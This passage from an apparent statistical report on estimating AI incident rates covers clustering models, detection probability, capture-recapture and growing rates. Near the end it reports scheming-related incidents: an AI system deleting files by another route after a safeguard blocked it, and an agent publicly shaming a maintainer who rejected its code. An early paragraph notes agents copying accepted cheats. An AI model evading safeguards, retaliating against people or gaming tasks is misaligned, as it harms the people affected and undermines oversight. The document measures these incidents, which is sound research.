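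These figures also don't give a reliable branching ratio for AI incidents, because the ratio depends heavily on how many agents share a record. Seeing an accepted cheat raised an agent's chance of cheating by about 0.9, which could produce up to 2.7 further cheats in a team of four and 13.5 in a team of sixteen. The task was unusual in that honest work could never pass. And a public database might list a whole outbreak among agents as one incident, so triggering would make that incident more severe without adding to the count.

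Incident databases can't easily settle the question either, because reports also cluster for reasons other than one incident triggering another. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* points out that incident counts depend on the scale of deployment, reporting delays and media attention as well as the true rate of harm. The study used AIID reports to infer which phase of a risk's life cycle self-driving cars were in. The results agreed with California's mandatory reports barely more often than expected by chance.

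Some clustering of serious AI incidents therefore seems likely, but any estimate of its strength is close to a guess. With five incidents in ten years, a branching ratio of 0.5 would raise the relative error in the estimated rate from 45% to about 89%. Until someone measures the ratio for serious incidents, it seems reasonable to report the error for several values, such as 0, 0.2 and 0.5.

### Events per parameter

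A regulator might want to know whether one kind of incident leads to another, for example whether fraud with cloned voices inspires political deepfakes. The Hawkes process extends to this case by giving each type of event its own rate. For type $p$ it is

$$\lambda_p(t) = \lambda_{0,p} + \sum_{t_j < t} \eta_{p,m_j}\, b\, e^{-b(t - t_j)},$$

where $m_j$ is the type of event $j$, and $\eta_{p,q}$ is the mean number of type-$p$ events that one type-$q$ event directly triggers. With $M$ types there are $M^2$ of these interaction terms. A model with ten types has 100 of them, plus ten background rates and the fading speed $b$, for a total of 111 parameters.

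Raza and Smith (2026), in *Massively Parallel Exact Inference for Hawkes Processes*, tested how accurately they could estimate the parameters of such models. They simulated records of one million events with 50 to 1,000 event types, fitted the model to each record and compared the estimates with the true values. The table gives the average relative errors over 30 simulations of each size.

| Types | Events per interaction term | Error in background rates | Error in interaction terms |
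|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 400 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 100 | 6.1% | 2.9% |
| 250 | 16 | 9.3% | 4.4% |
| 500 | 4 | 18.9% | 10.2% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 39.4% | 62.5% |

Errors stayed below 10% with 16 or more events per interaction term. By that standard, a model with ten types of AI incident would need about 1,600 events. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts incidents into 24 subdomains, and a model that treated each as a type would have 576 interaction terms and need 9,216 events. That is slightly more than the 9,001 distinct incidents in the three merged public databases, and fewer than half of those have a known starting date.

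Even 1,600 events are probably far too few for ten types. In the 250-type simulation, each type had 4,000 events on average, but 1,600 events across ten types average only 160 each. If each event of one type triggers 0.1 events of another, those 160 events trigger about 16. Even if an analyst knew exactly which 16 they were, the estimate of that interaction term would have an error of 25%. Reducing the error to 10% would take 100 triggered events, which requires about 1,000 events of the first type and 10,000 in all. A high ratio of events to parameters therefore doesn't guarantee precise estimates, though a low ratio is a useful warning.

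Raza and Smith also tested their method under favourable conditions. The fitted model had the same form as the one that generated the data, and most of the true interaction terms were zero. Real incidents are unevenly spread across types. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents, while the socioeconomic and environmental domain has never had more than three in a year. Ten years at that rate would provide at most 30 events from which to estimate everything that influences such incidents.

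### Bias when random and bursty events mix

Even a model with two parameters can give wrong estimates if it has to sort events into kinds that the record doesn't label. In *Burstiness Scale*, Alves, Assunção and Vaz de Melo (2016) combine a Poisson process with a bursty process, in which each gap between events tends to be similar in length to the one before. The model's two parameters are the Poisson rate and the median gap in the bursty part. The researchers ran 9,000 simulations, each with 100 to 1,000 events and a bursty share of 10% to 90%.

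The estimated Poisson rate was usually close to the true rate, but it became unreliable when there were few random events, such as about 20 out of 200. Estimates of the bursty part were worse. The estimated median gap was too long in every setting, and the bias grew with the share of random events. Because a longer gap implies fewer bursty events, an analyst would underestimate how much of the record came from bursts.

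More data alone may not remove the bias. Alves and colleagues think it comes from approximations that their fitting method needs because the events have no labels. To correct it, they delete events that probably belong to the random part, take the median of the remaining gaps, and average the result over many repetitions. This reduced the error considerably, but the estimates were still unstable when there were few bursty events.

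Detecting bursts was easier than measuring them. A likelihood-ratio test almost always rejected a pure Poisson process when at least 40% of events were bursty, but often failed to reject it when only 10% were. The bursts in this model are strong, so detecting weaker clustering would presumably take more than a few hundred events.

### Sharing, penalties and model comparison

The simplest way to reduce the number of events needed is to make types share parameters. In the ten-type model, one branching ratio could apply to triggering within a type and another to triggering between types, which leaves 13 parameters instead of 111. Raza and Smith's simulations illustrate the benefit of sharing. All types had the same fading speed, and the error in its estimate stayed below 2% even with 1,000 types. However, a model with shared branching ratios can't represent a single type that triggers far more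 events than the others, even if the data clearly show one.

Partial pooling is a compromise, in which each type keeps its own rate but borrows information from the rest. If rates across types average 1 per year and have a standard deviation of half that, then knowing them is worth four events in four years, by the rule for prior knowledge given earlier. A type with three events in ten years has an estimated rate of 0.3 per year on its own, with an error of 58%. Pooling changes the estimate to 7/14, or 0.5, and the error to 38%. This is an improvement if nothing sets the type apart, but if its rate really is 0.3, pooling has made the estimate two thirds too high. (The same method can pool successive generations of AI models, with the same risk.)

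A penalty keeps all 100 interaction terms but pushes the weak ones towards zero. Raza and Smith subtract an amount from the log-likelihood that grows with each interaction between different types, and they exempt any above 0.05 to avoid shrinking strong influences. This works well if most types don't affect each other, as in their simulations, but it could mislead if many weak influences add up. If each event triggers 0.04 events of each of the nine other types, every term is small enough for the penalty to erase, but together they give a branching ratio of 0.36 and a dispersion index of 2.4. An analyst who concluded that there was no triggering would report a margin of error about a third too small.

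Analysts can choose how many parameters to keep by comparing models on the same data. One common measure, the Akaike information criterion, favors a larger model only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than one per extra parameter. The 111-parameter model would therefore need a log-likelihood more than 98 higher than that of the 13-parameter version, which would be hard to achieve with a few hundred incidents. But the criterion ranks only the models the analyst included, and all of them may be wrong.

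Comparing raw likelihoods is riskier still. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) compares three models of alerts from software that detects network intrusions. On a 1% sample of the data, the Hawkes process had the highest likelihood. Its likelihood could hardly have been lower than that of the constant-rate Poisson process, which is a Hawkes process with a branching ratio of zero. On the full data, the estimated triggering was much weaker, and the alerts looked more like a Poisson process whose rate changed smoothly over time. A fairer test is to fit each model to the earlier part of a record and see how well it predicts the rest, but a record of 20 or 30 serious AI incidents is too short to divide.

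## Incidents that never enter the record

Missing events cause an error that doesn't shrink as a record grows. The other errors described so far do shrink, though more slowly when incidents cluster. Someone who knew that a database catches half of all incidents could correct the error from missing events by doubling the estimated rate. But nobody knows what fraction of AI incidents the databases catch, and nobody can work it out from a single list of incidents.

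### How incidents get lost

According to Mengesha and colleagues, an incident has to pass six stages to reach a public database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that an AI system was involved, make a record that survives, and pass it to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the incident has to fit the database's definition. The detection probability is the product of the chances at each stage. If 70% of incidents get through each stage, the database records 12% of them. If 50% do, it records 1.6%. A modest disagreement about each stage can therefore change the estimated share of incidents recorded by a factor of more than seven.

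The chance of being recorded also differs greatly between kinds of incident. A shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the United States will almost certainly enter a database. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. Nobody affected can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having described the problem. Allmendinger and colleagues also warn that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies and the harms that journalists choose to report.

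Chance and individual effort also affect which incidents are recorded. By the time of Mengesha and colleagues' study, 123 named people had sent the AIID 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, and most contributors sent in articles they happened to read. An editor writing for the AI Incident Database (2026) describes noticing reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo and then searching local coverage for earlier cases. The resulting cluster of Kosovo incidents partly reflects that search. Similarly, the largest block of records in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues failures of AI agents, comes from one independent research site, and the paper concludes that none of its counts is an estimate of how often failures happen.

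The detection probability also depends on what counts as an event. Of the 12 AIID entries that matched the search for chatbots and self-harm in 2025, six were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. The others were safety tests and articles summarising many cases. If each of the estimated 4 million harmful conversations that year counts as an event, the six cases mean that about one event in 700,000 entered the database. But most of those conversations presumably didn't lead to a death, so the detection probability for deaths must be far higher.

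For a catastrophe that kills hundreds of people, it should be higher still, because the event itself would be hard to miss. The second stage would be more likely to fail. For example, investigators might not discover that an AI model had helped someone cause a disease outbreak.

### Why a longer record doesn't help

Suppose that events follow a Poisson process with rate $\lambda$ and that each one enters the record with probability $p$, independently of the others. The recorded events then form a Poisson process with rate $p\lambda$. For $n$ recorded events in exposure $T$, the log-likelihood is

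$$\ell(\lambda, p) = n\log(p\lambda) - p\lambda T.$$

The probability of the recorded data depends only on the product of the true rate $\lambda$ and the probability $p$ that an incident is recorded. Five recorded incidents in ten years are equally probable whether the true rate is 0.5 per year and the database records every incident, or the true rate is 5 per year and it records a tenth of them. Statisticians say that $p$ and $\lambda$ are not separately identifiable.

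With two unknowns, the Fisher information becomes a matrix. For $\log\lambda$ and $\log p$ it is

$$I = p\lambda T \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Fisher information matrix has a determinant of zero because raising $\log\lambda$ and lowering $\log p$ by the same amount leaves the likelihood unchanged. The matrix therefore has no inverse. The Cramér–Rao bound relies on that inverse, so it sets no finite limit on the variance of an estimate of $\lambda$. A longer record multiplies all four entries of the matrix by the same number, so the determinant stays at zero.

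Since $p$ can't exceed 1, the true rate is still at least as high as the recorded one. With five recorded incidents in ten years, the lower confidence limit of 0.16 per year remains valid, but the upper limit of 1.17 does not.

Even the minimum requires a list without duplicates or false entries. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for US cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and found 77 matches. Removing duplicates and articles about general trends left three individual cases. The monitor groups articles that appear within four days of each other, so a later story about the same incident can become a separate entry.

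Comparisons between periods are more reliable than absolute rates, because $p$, the fraction of incidents that get recorded, cancels out of a ratio if it is constant. If $p$ rises, the recorded rate will rise even when the risk hasn't changed.

### What outside knowledge of the detection probability is worth

An analyst who has some evidence about $p$ from elsewhere can correct the estimate. On a logarithmic scale, the correction is a subtraction:

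$$\log\hat\lambda = \log(n/T) - \log\hat p.$$

If the two errors are independent, their variances add. The variance of $\log(n/T)$ is about $1/n$, the square of the relative standard error, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\log\hat\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{n} + \mathrm{Var}(\log\hat p).$$

More events reduce only the first term. Suppose an analyst is 95% sure that $p$ lies between 0.1 and 0.9, which is within a factor of three of 0.3. The standard deviation of $\log p$ is then $\ln 3/1.96$, or 0.56, and its variance is 0.31. A complete record of about three events would give the same variance, so the estimate of the rate can't be more precise than that, however many events the database contains.

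The table gives the margin of error for the true rate, as the factor by which it could plausibly be higher or lower than the estimate. (The figures are approximate for small counts.)

| Recorded events | $p$ known exactly | $p$ known to within a factor of 3 | $p$ known to within a factor of 10 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 10.9 |
| 30 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10.3 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 10.1 |
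| 9,001 | 1.02 | 3.0 | 10.0 |

If $p$ is uncertain by a factor of three, going from ten events to a hundred narrows the margin of error only from a factor of 3.5 to a factor of 3.1. The merged databases contain 9,001 incidents, or about 840 a year. With this much uncertainty about $p$, the true rate could be anywhere from about 940 to 8,400 a year.

Studying $p$ itself is usually more productive. An analyst could find $m$ incidents through another source, such as insurance claims or hospital records, and check how many of them are in the database. The variance of $\log\hat p$ would then be about $(1-p)/(mp)$. If $p$ is 0.3, about 55 such incidents would be enough to estimate it to within a factor of 1.5. With ten recorded events, the margin of error for the rate would then fall from a factor of 3.5 to a factor of 2.1. Recording ninety more events would reduce it much less. However, the 55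 incidents would have to be representative, and incidents that lead to an insurance claim are probably more likely than most to reach the news.

### Missing events hide patterns

Random losses also make a regular process look like a Poisson process. Suppose the true gaps have mean $\mu$ and coefficient of variation $c$. If events go missing at random, a recorded gap is the sum of $K$ true gaps, where $K$ is the number of events up to and including the next recorded one. $K$ has mean $1/p$ and variance $(1-p)/p^2$. The recorded gap therefore has mean $\mu/p$ and variance

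$$\frac{c^2\mu^2}{p} + \frac{(1-p)\mu^2}{p^2}.$$

The first term comes from variation in the true gaps, and the second from variation in how many of them run together. Dividing by the squared mean gives the squared coefficient of variation of the recorded gaps:

$$c_p^2 = 1 - p + pc^2.$$

As the recorded fraction $p$ falls, the apparent coefficient of variation approaches 1, the value for a Poisson process, whatever the true pattern. A coefficient of 0.5, typical of large earthquakes on one fault, appears as 0.79 if half the events are recorded and 0.96 if a tenth are. Even equally spaced events appear to have a coefficient of 0.95 when nine in ten are missing.

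Detecting the pattern then takes far more data. With a complete record, about 30 gaps are enough to detect a Weibull shape of 1.5, which has a coefficient of variation of 0.68. If half the events are missing, the coefficient rises to about 0.86, and by the same calculation detection takes roughly 190 recorded gaps, or about 380 real events.

An analyst who knew the true pattern could in principle solve the formula for $p$, but the estimate would be very rough. With about 50 recorded gaps, chance alone moves the coefficient of variation of a nearly Poisson record by about 0.14, which is almost the whole difference between recording half the events and recording a tenth. The method doesn't work at all for a true Poisson process, since $c_p$ is 1 for every $p$.

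The same formula applies to clustering, with the dispersion index $D$ in place of $c^2$. A Hawkes process with a branching ratio of 0.5 has a dispersion index of 4, but if only a random tenth of its events are recorded, the index of the record is 1.3. Hardiman and Bouchaud's formula would then give a branching ratio of 0.12 instead of 0.5. This calculation assumes that each event is lost independently, which is doubtful for news. One widely covered incident may lead journalists to look for similar ones, so that the record keeps whole clusters or even exaggerates them.

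Losing one continuous stretch of a record is a more manageable problem if the analyst knows which stretch is missing. Van Lieshout (2016), in *Likelihood based inference for partially observed renewal processes*, simulated events separated by gamma-distributed gaps with shape 2 and a rate parameter $\nu$ of 40, then deleted the middle of each record. Estimates of $\nu$ from the complete gaps alone averaged 42.1 when the remaining windows were long, but 128.1 when they were very short. Only short gaps fit inside a short window, so events seem more frequent than they are.

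The remedy was to simulate many possible versions of the missing stretch, consistent with the events on either side, and average the likelihood over them. The estimates then averaged about 41 for every window length, but their standard error rose from 4.8 to 21.4 as more of the record was missing. Van Lieshout applied the method to 327 calls about stomach complaints to a British medical helpline in September and October 2001. The record had no calls from 13 to 30 September, and the results suggested that about 150 might be missing. AI incident databases rarely have such obvious gaps.

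### A test against mandatory reports

Most AI harms have no complete record to compare with a database. Collisions involving self-driving cars in California are an exception, because companies that test the cars must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues used these reports as the standard for checking the AIID. They took 75 AIID incidents from July 2014 to February 2025 and compared monthly counts for the period from January 2019, when the two records overlap.

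The correlation between the monthly counts of AIID incidents and California collisions was 0.123. Shifting the AIID series by two months to allow for slow reporting raised it to 0.199. This was the highest value at any lag up to six months, but it was still not statistically significant. The phases that the researchers inferred from each record, such as rapid expansion or a stable level of harm, matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The resulting kappa was 0.062, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The AIID had no incidents in 54% of the months, while California had at least one collision in every month.

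The clearest failure came in October 2023, when Cruise suspended its driverless cars after one of them dragged a pedestrian. The collisions Cruise reported to California fell almost to zero, but the AIID series rose over the next six months because press coverage had surged.

How damaging is a correlation of 0.123? The period contains 74 months (the study says 85, which doesn't fit its dates), and from that many months the 95% range runs from about −0.1 to 0.34. A low value is also partly what random losses would produce. If a database catches a random fraction $p$ of events, and the monthly totals have dispersion index $D$, the expected correlation is

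$$\sqrt{\frac{pD}{1-p+pD}}.$$

If collisions followed a Poisson distribution and the AIID incidents were a random tenth of them, the two monthly counts would have a correlation of only 0.32, just inside the range. But California's monthly totals reached 22 and probably varied more than Poisson counts as companies expanded and paused their testing. If the variance of those totals were three times their mean, the expected correlation would be 0.5, which is outside the range. So the AIID incidents were probably not a random sample of the collisions.

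Part of the mismatch comes from definitions. The 75 incidents include some from outside California, others involving Tesla's driver-assistance software, and one involving the Waze navigation app during a wildfire. None of these belongs in California's record of self-driving collisions. So although the test shows that the AIID is a poor guide to monthly collisions, it doesn't give a detection probability.

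The lack of an estimate for how likely the AIID is to record an incident affects any comparison with human drivers. From December 2020 to November 2024, the AIID recorded 39 incidents, while autonomous vehicles drove 23.4 million miles in California, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. Human drivers have roughly 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, but Abraham and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two rates because the AIID also includes near misses and incidents outside California. If the AIID recorded only a tenth of comparable events, the true rate would be about 17 per million miles.

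Events can also disappear from an analysis after they enter a database. An analyst who used the highest severity rating to pick out the worst of the 75 incidents would have found none, even though a Tesla driver died in 2016 and an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. The rating was meant for national-security impact.

Abraham and colleagues reply that people who know the industry can recover some of what the statistics miss. They set aside the Tesla cases, concentrated on California, and assumed that companies don't knowingly make their cars less safe, so that incidents rise mainly with miles driven. On that basis, they picked out three turning points in the AIID reports. Waymo's first incident, in February 2016, showed that the risk had reached California. A Cruise crash in June 2022 showed that a second company was expanding there, and the accident in October 2023 led Cruise to withdraw.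 They say that two of these dates match the boundaries of the period of greatest risk.

This is a reasonable use of the reports, which contain much more than a date. But the readers already knew how the industry had developed when they read them. The changes they found were also in exposure, as the study acknowledges, rather than in risk per mile. Expert reading can show when a company began driving more, but not how many collisions are missing. It would also be harder to apply to chatbots or deepfakes, which have no small set of operators with known fleets.

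### Late reports

Some incidents are missing only temporarily. In the self-driving study, reports came an average of 170 days after the incident. Abraham and colleagues fitted a delay model with a median of only about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports accounts for most of the average. Deepfakes reach the news much faster, with a median delay of one day since 2021. Across the merged databases, Allmendinger and colleagues found that an incident's listed date came a median of 117 days after the harm began, and at least 485 days after for a quarter of incidents.

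If those delays are typical, the databases now contain only about half of the incidents from last year that they will eventually list. A steady 20 incidents a year would look like a sudden fall to ten. Epidemiologists correct for this by nowcasting, which means dividing each recent count by the fraction of events that would normally have been reported by then. An analyst who finds ten incidents from the past year would divide by one half and estimate 20.

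Nowcasting relies on reporting delays, which are known only for incidents that someone eventually reported. It therefore estimates how many incidents will enter the record and leaves out those that nobody ever reports.

### Estimating missing events from overlapping lists

Capture–recapture is the main statistical method for estimating how many incidents never enter the record. Ecologists developed it to count animals by marking the ones they catch and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. For incidents, two lists replace the two catches.

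Suppose one database has 40 incidents, another has 30, and 12 are in both. The first database contains 12 of the second's 30 incidents, or 40%. If those 30 are typical, the first database has caught 40% of all incidents, so there must be about 100. In general, for lists of $n_1$ and $n_2$ incidents with $m$ in common,

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

The two lists together contain 58 different incidents, which leaves an estimated 42 on neither list. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the detection probabilities of the two lists, the relative standard error of $\hat N$ is about $\sqrt{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)/m}$, which is 19% here. The number of incidents on both lists, $m$, has the most influence on precision, much as the number of events does for a rate.

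The method assumes that being on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other. Two news-based databases are likely to break this assumption. Suppose there were 200 incidents, but only 100 received any press coverage. Both databases would draw on those 100, and the calculation would give the same answer of 100. The overlap between the databases would not reveal the other 100. The estimate can also be too high if the editors of one database avoid incidents that the other already covers, because this shrinks the overlap.

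With three or more lists, analysts can model some of the dependence between the lists, but they still need an assumption that they can't test with the data. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, found that the method's intervals can fail without warning when losses depend on the kind of event.

Zens and Sigman (2026) applied this method to migrant deaths at sea in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*. They started from 1,562 recorded deadly incidents between 2014 and 2025, in which 25,712 people died or went missing. They sorted the sources for each incident into four lists: international organisations, governments, non-governmental groups and the media. Using a model that allows the lists to depend on one another and on the number of deaths, they estimated that the true number of incidents was between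 2,170 and 2,952, so the record contains 53% to 72% of them.

That range is within a factor of about 1.2 of its midpoint, far better than the factor of three in the earlier example. But nobody knows the true number, so the estimate can't be checked. All four lists come from a single project, whose staff may not have noted every source for every incident. Unrecorded sources would make the lists appear to overlap less than they do, which would make the estimate too high.

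Zens and Sigman also found that incidents with more deaths were more likely to be reported. The record therefore includes 62% to 81% of deaths, but a smaller share of incidents. AI incidents probably follow the same pattern, which would make severe incidents look more common relative to minor ones than they are.

No one seems to have published an estimate of missing AI incidents based on the overlap between databases. Popchanovska and colleagues combined the three main databases without removing incidents that appear in more than one. Allmendinger and colleagues did remove them, which left 2,872 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC and another 6,129 that came only from the OECD's monitor. An estimate would also require knowing how many of the 2,872 were in the OECD's monitor. The formula gives a total of about 20,500 incidents if that number was 1,000, and about 38,000 if it was 500.

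Either figure would probably be too low, because the databases aren't independent. Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and the OECD's monitor share many of their sources. A table in *Kaleidoscope Academic Conference Proceedings 2024* (2024) lists AIAAIC as the submitter of 25 AIID incidents, about 4% of the total at the time. At best, the overlap could show how many incidents reach the news without entering a database. It would provide almost no information about those that never reach the news. The OECD's *AI Incidents* page suggests that incidents in the media and academic publications are a small subset of the total.

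A more useful second list would come from a source that doesn't depend on journalists, such as court files, insurance claims or companies' internal records. Companies' public filings are too sparse for this. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to securities filings, the companies involved had reported fewer than 2% themselves. At that rate, a database would need about 600 incidents to share even 12 with the filings.

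Serious incidents are too rare for a precise estimate even with two good, independent lists. If one list has five serious incidents, the other has four, and they share two, the estimated total is ten. The estimate would be 20 if they shared one, and about seven if they shared three.

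## Rates that change during the record

A longer record makes an estimate more precise only if the old events and the recent ones come from the same process. For AI they probably don't, because people use these systems far more each year and developers replace their models every few months. Any record long enough to contain several serious incidents will therefore also span large changes in the rate, and its older events will add much less precision than the same number of recent ones would.

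### How much of the past counts

Suppose the rate doubles every $D$ years and is now $\lambda_0$. At $a$ years before today it was $\lambda_0 e^{-ga}$, where $g = \ln 2/D$ is the growth rate. Adding up the expected events over the whole past gives

$$N = \int_0^\infty \lambda_0 e^{-ga}\,da = \frac{\lambda_0}{g} = \frac{D}{\ln 2}\,\lambda_0 \approx 1.44\,D\lambda_0.$$

If events now occur at a rate of two a year and that rate has doubled every year, the whole past contains about 2.9 events on average. Half of them fall in the last year and 97% in the last five, so extending the record from five years to fifty adds an average of 0.09 events. The relative error therefore can't fall below about 59%, however far back the record goes, whereas fifty years at a constant rate of two a year would give 100 events and an error of 10%.

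An analyst who ignores the growth and divides the count by the number of years tends to underestimate today's rate. Over the last three years this process averages 0.84 events a year, less than half of today's rate. Over the last year it averages 1.44, which is closer, but a one-year window usually contains only one or two events.

### When the growth rate is unknown

The 59% assumes that the analyst knows how fast the rate is growing. Usually the same few events have to supply the growth rate as well. Write $\theta$ for $\log\lambda_0$ and $a_i$ for the age of event $i$. The general formula for the log-likelihood then becomes

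$$\ell(\theta, g) = N\theta - g\sum_i a_i - \frac{e^\theta}{g}.$$

Taking second derivatives gives the Fisher information matrix for $\theta$ and $g$, and inverting it gives their variances:

$$I = N\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1/g \\ -1/g & 2/g^2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad I^{-1} = \frac{1}{N}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & g \\ g & g^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top-left entry of the inverse, $2/N$, is the variance of the estimated log of today's rate, twice what it would be if the growth rate were known. The off-diagonal entry is positive, so errors in the estimates of today's rate and the growth rate tend to go in the same direction. If a record happens to contain too many recent events, both estimates will be too high.

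Forecasts combine both errors. The log of the rate $h$ years from now is $\theta + gh$, which has variance

$$\frac{2 + 2gh + g^2h^2}{N} = \frac{1 + (1+gh)^2}{N}.$$

The table applies this to the example of two events a year with yearly doubling. The margin of error is the factor by which the true rate could plausibly be higher or lower than the estimate. (The formula is for large samples, so these factors are rough.)

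| Years ahead | Expected rate per year | Margin of error from the 2.9 events available | Events needed for a 25% error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 32 |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 62 |
| 2 | 8 | 20 | 107 |
| 5 | 64 | 200 | 335 |

If the doubling continued, the record would reach 62 events in about four and a half years, enough to forecast one year ahead to within 25%. By then serious incidents would be happening almost every week.

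Even if the true rate is constant, allowing for a trend makes the estimate of the current rate less precise. In a record of fixed length, the variance of the estimate's logarithm rises from $1/N$ to $4/N$, because the analyst has to extend the trend line from the middle of the record to its end. For the five events in ten years, the relative error rises from 45% to 89%. Their average date is 5.4 years into the record, close to the middle, so they fit a constant rate well, but they are also compatible with a rate that doubled every three years or halved every four.

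### Machines that improve, and sudden jumps

Engineers have a standard model for a machine whose failure rate changes as it gets older, called the power-law process. Its rate has the same form as in the Weibull model,

$$\lambda(t) = \frac{k}{\beta}\left(\frac{t}{\beta}\right)^{k-1},$$

but $t$ is the time since the machine entered service instead of the time since its last failure. A repair gets the machine running again without making it new. When $k$ is above 1 the machine is wearing out, and when $k$ is below 1 it is improving, as a prototype does when its builders fix each flaw they find. With $k = 0.5$, a machine that fails ten times in its first year should fail only ten more times in the next three.

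For $n$ failures at times $t_i$ in a record of length $T$, the maximum-likelihood estimates are

$$\hat k = \frac{n}{\sum_i \ln(T/t_i)}, \qquad \hat\lambda(T) = \frac{\hat k\,n}{T}.$$

The five events give $\hat k = 1.24$ and a current rate of 0.62 per year instead of 0.5. A power-law process is the same as exponential growth when time is measured on a logarithmic scale, so the variance is again $2/n$ and the relative error is 63%.

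This model suits a single AI system whose developer patches it after release. It is harder to apply to AI in general because the estimate of $k$ depends on the start date, and nobody can say what that date is.

A rate can also jump, and the analyst then has to start a new count from that change point. Suppose 20 incidents occur in ten years, and then a new product triples the rate from two a year to six. About three more incidents are expected in the next six months. Using all 23 incidents gives a rate of 2.2 per year, which is far too low even though the reported error is only 21%. Using only the last three gives roughly the correct rate of six per year, with an error of 58%.

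Noticing the jump also takes time. After 18 months, the old rate would have produced three incidents on average and the new one nine. An alarm set to go off at seven incidents would catch the change 79% of the time, and would go off 3% of the time if the rate hadn't changed. Developers might release several more models in those 18 months, each of which could change the rate again. And if the analyst doesn't know when the jump happened and searches the record for the date where one looks most likely, false alarms become more common.

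### Three reasons for a rising count

The number of incidents recorded each year is the product of how much people use AI, how dangerous each use is, and the probability that an incident is recorded. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rates of these three factors add up, and the incident count alone can't separate them. If the count quadruples, use may have quadrupled with no change in danger, use and the probability of recording may each have doubled, or each use may have become four times as dangerous.

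These causes call for different responses. If use has grown, a regulator needs more staff to handle incidents, but the systems may be as safe as before. If each use has become more dangerous, that points to a fault in the models or in how people deploy them. If only reporting has grown, nothing has become more dangerous.

### A fivefold rise in reports of scheming

The clearest published example of a fast-rising count concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers or users don't share. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for posts that shared screenshots or links showing an AI system misbehaving. They collected about 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026. A cheap language model reduced these to 183,420, and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the strength of the evidence in each from 0 to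 9. After they merged duplicates, 698 incidents scored 5 or more.

The researchers call these incidents "scheming-related" because many show misaligned or covert behaviour but not both. In one, a safeguard stopped a system from deleting some files, and the system found another way to delete them. In the highest-scoring incident, a volunteer rejected an agent's code from a widely used software library, and the agent published a blog post shaming him. None of the 698 incidents was a catastrophe, and 516 had the lowest qualifying score.

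The first 32 days contained 65 incidents and the last 32 contained 319, a 4.9-fold increase, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the two periods with a Mann–Whitney test, which pairs every day in one period with every day in the other and counts how often the later day has more incidents. The later day had more in about 99% of the 1,024 pairs. If the rate hadn't changed, the probability of a result that extreme would be about five in a trillion.

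They also fitted a Poisson regression, in which the expected daily count grows by a constant percentage. The estimated growth was about 47% a month, or a doubling roughly every eight weeks. After they adjusted for the number of posts about scheming and the number of negative posts about AI, the estimate fell to about 27% a month. The variance of the daily counts was about 1.8 times the level expected under a Poisson model, but the trend was still significant after they allowed for this (p = 0.006).

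The number of recorded incidents increased, and general talk about scheming doesn't account for all of the increase. The remaining factor of 2.9 could come from wider use of AI agents without any change in their behaviour, since several popular agents and agent tools came out during those five months. People may also have become better at documenting what they saw. Shaffer Shane and colleagues raise these possibilities, but they can't tell which explanation is right because they don't know the total number of interactions in which a model could have schemed.

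The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the London think tank where the three researchers work, has since continued the count. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports 158 incidents in June and 306 in July (*报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%*, 2026). Incidents averaged 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, only slightly more than the earlier peak of 10.5 in March.

The fast growth therefore didn't last. If the fitted growth of 47% a month had continued after March, July would have had about 1,600 incidents, though the researchers made no such forecast. Sampling error, including the extra variance, would have put the July total between about 1,000 and 2,500, but the actual total was 306. The near-doubling from June to July is also much too large to be chance. Danger, use, attention and the details of the search could each have changed from month to month. A forecast formula that assumes steady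 growth doesn't allow for these changes, so the true uncertainty is at least as large as its margin of error.

With fewer incidents, even the growth within the five months would be hard to measure. Only 30 of the 698 incidents scored 7 or more. If those grew at the same pace as the rest, 30 events would narrow their growth rate only to between about 13% and 93% a month.

### Forecasts fitted to an incident database

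Yearly totals are less erratic than monthly ones, and one team of forecasters has used them to project the AIID's growth to 2030. Their model is a Poisson regression in which the growth rate can change in 2021 and recent years get extra weight.

They backtested the model by fitting it to the data up to one year and predicting the next. Each time, it predicted fewer incidents than the database recorded: 91 against 98 in 2022, 120 against 149 in 2023, and 204 against 215 in 2024. The average error was 11%, compared with 14% for a simple rule that scaled up the average of the previous three years. That small advantage came entirely from 2024, since the simple rule was closer in both of the other years.

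The backtests provide even less evidence about the margins of error, because the forecasters adjusted the width of their 90% ranges until all three results fell inside. Three successes would be weak evidence even without the adjustment, since ranges that contain the truth only half the time would contain all three results in one test out of eight.

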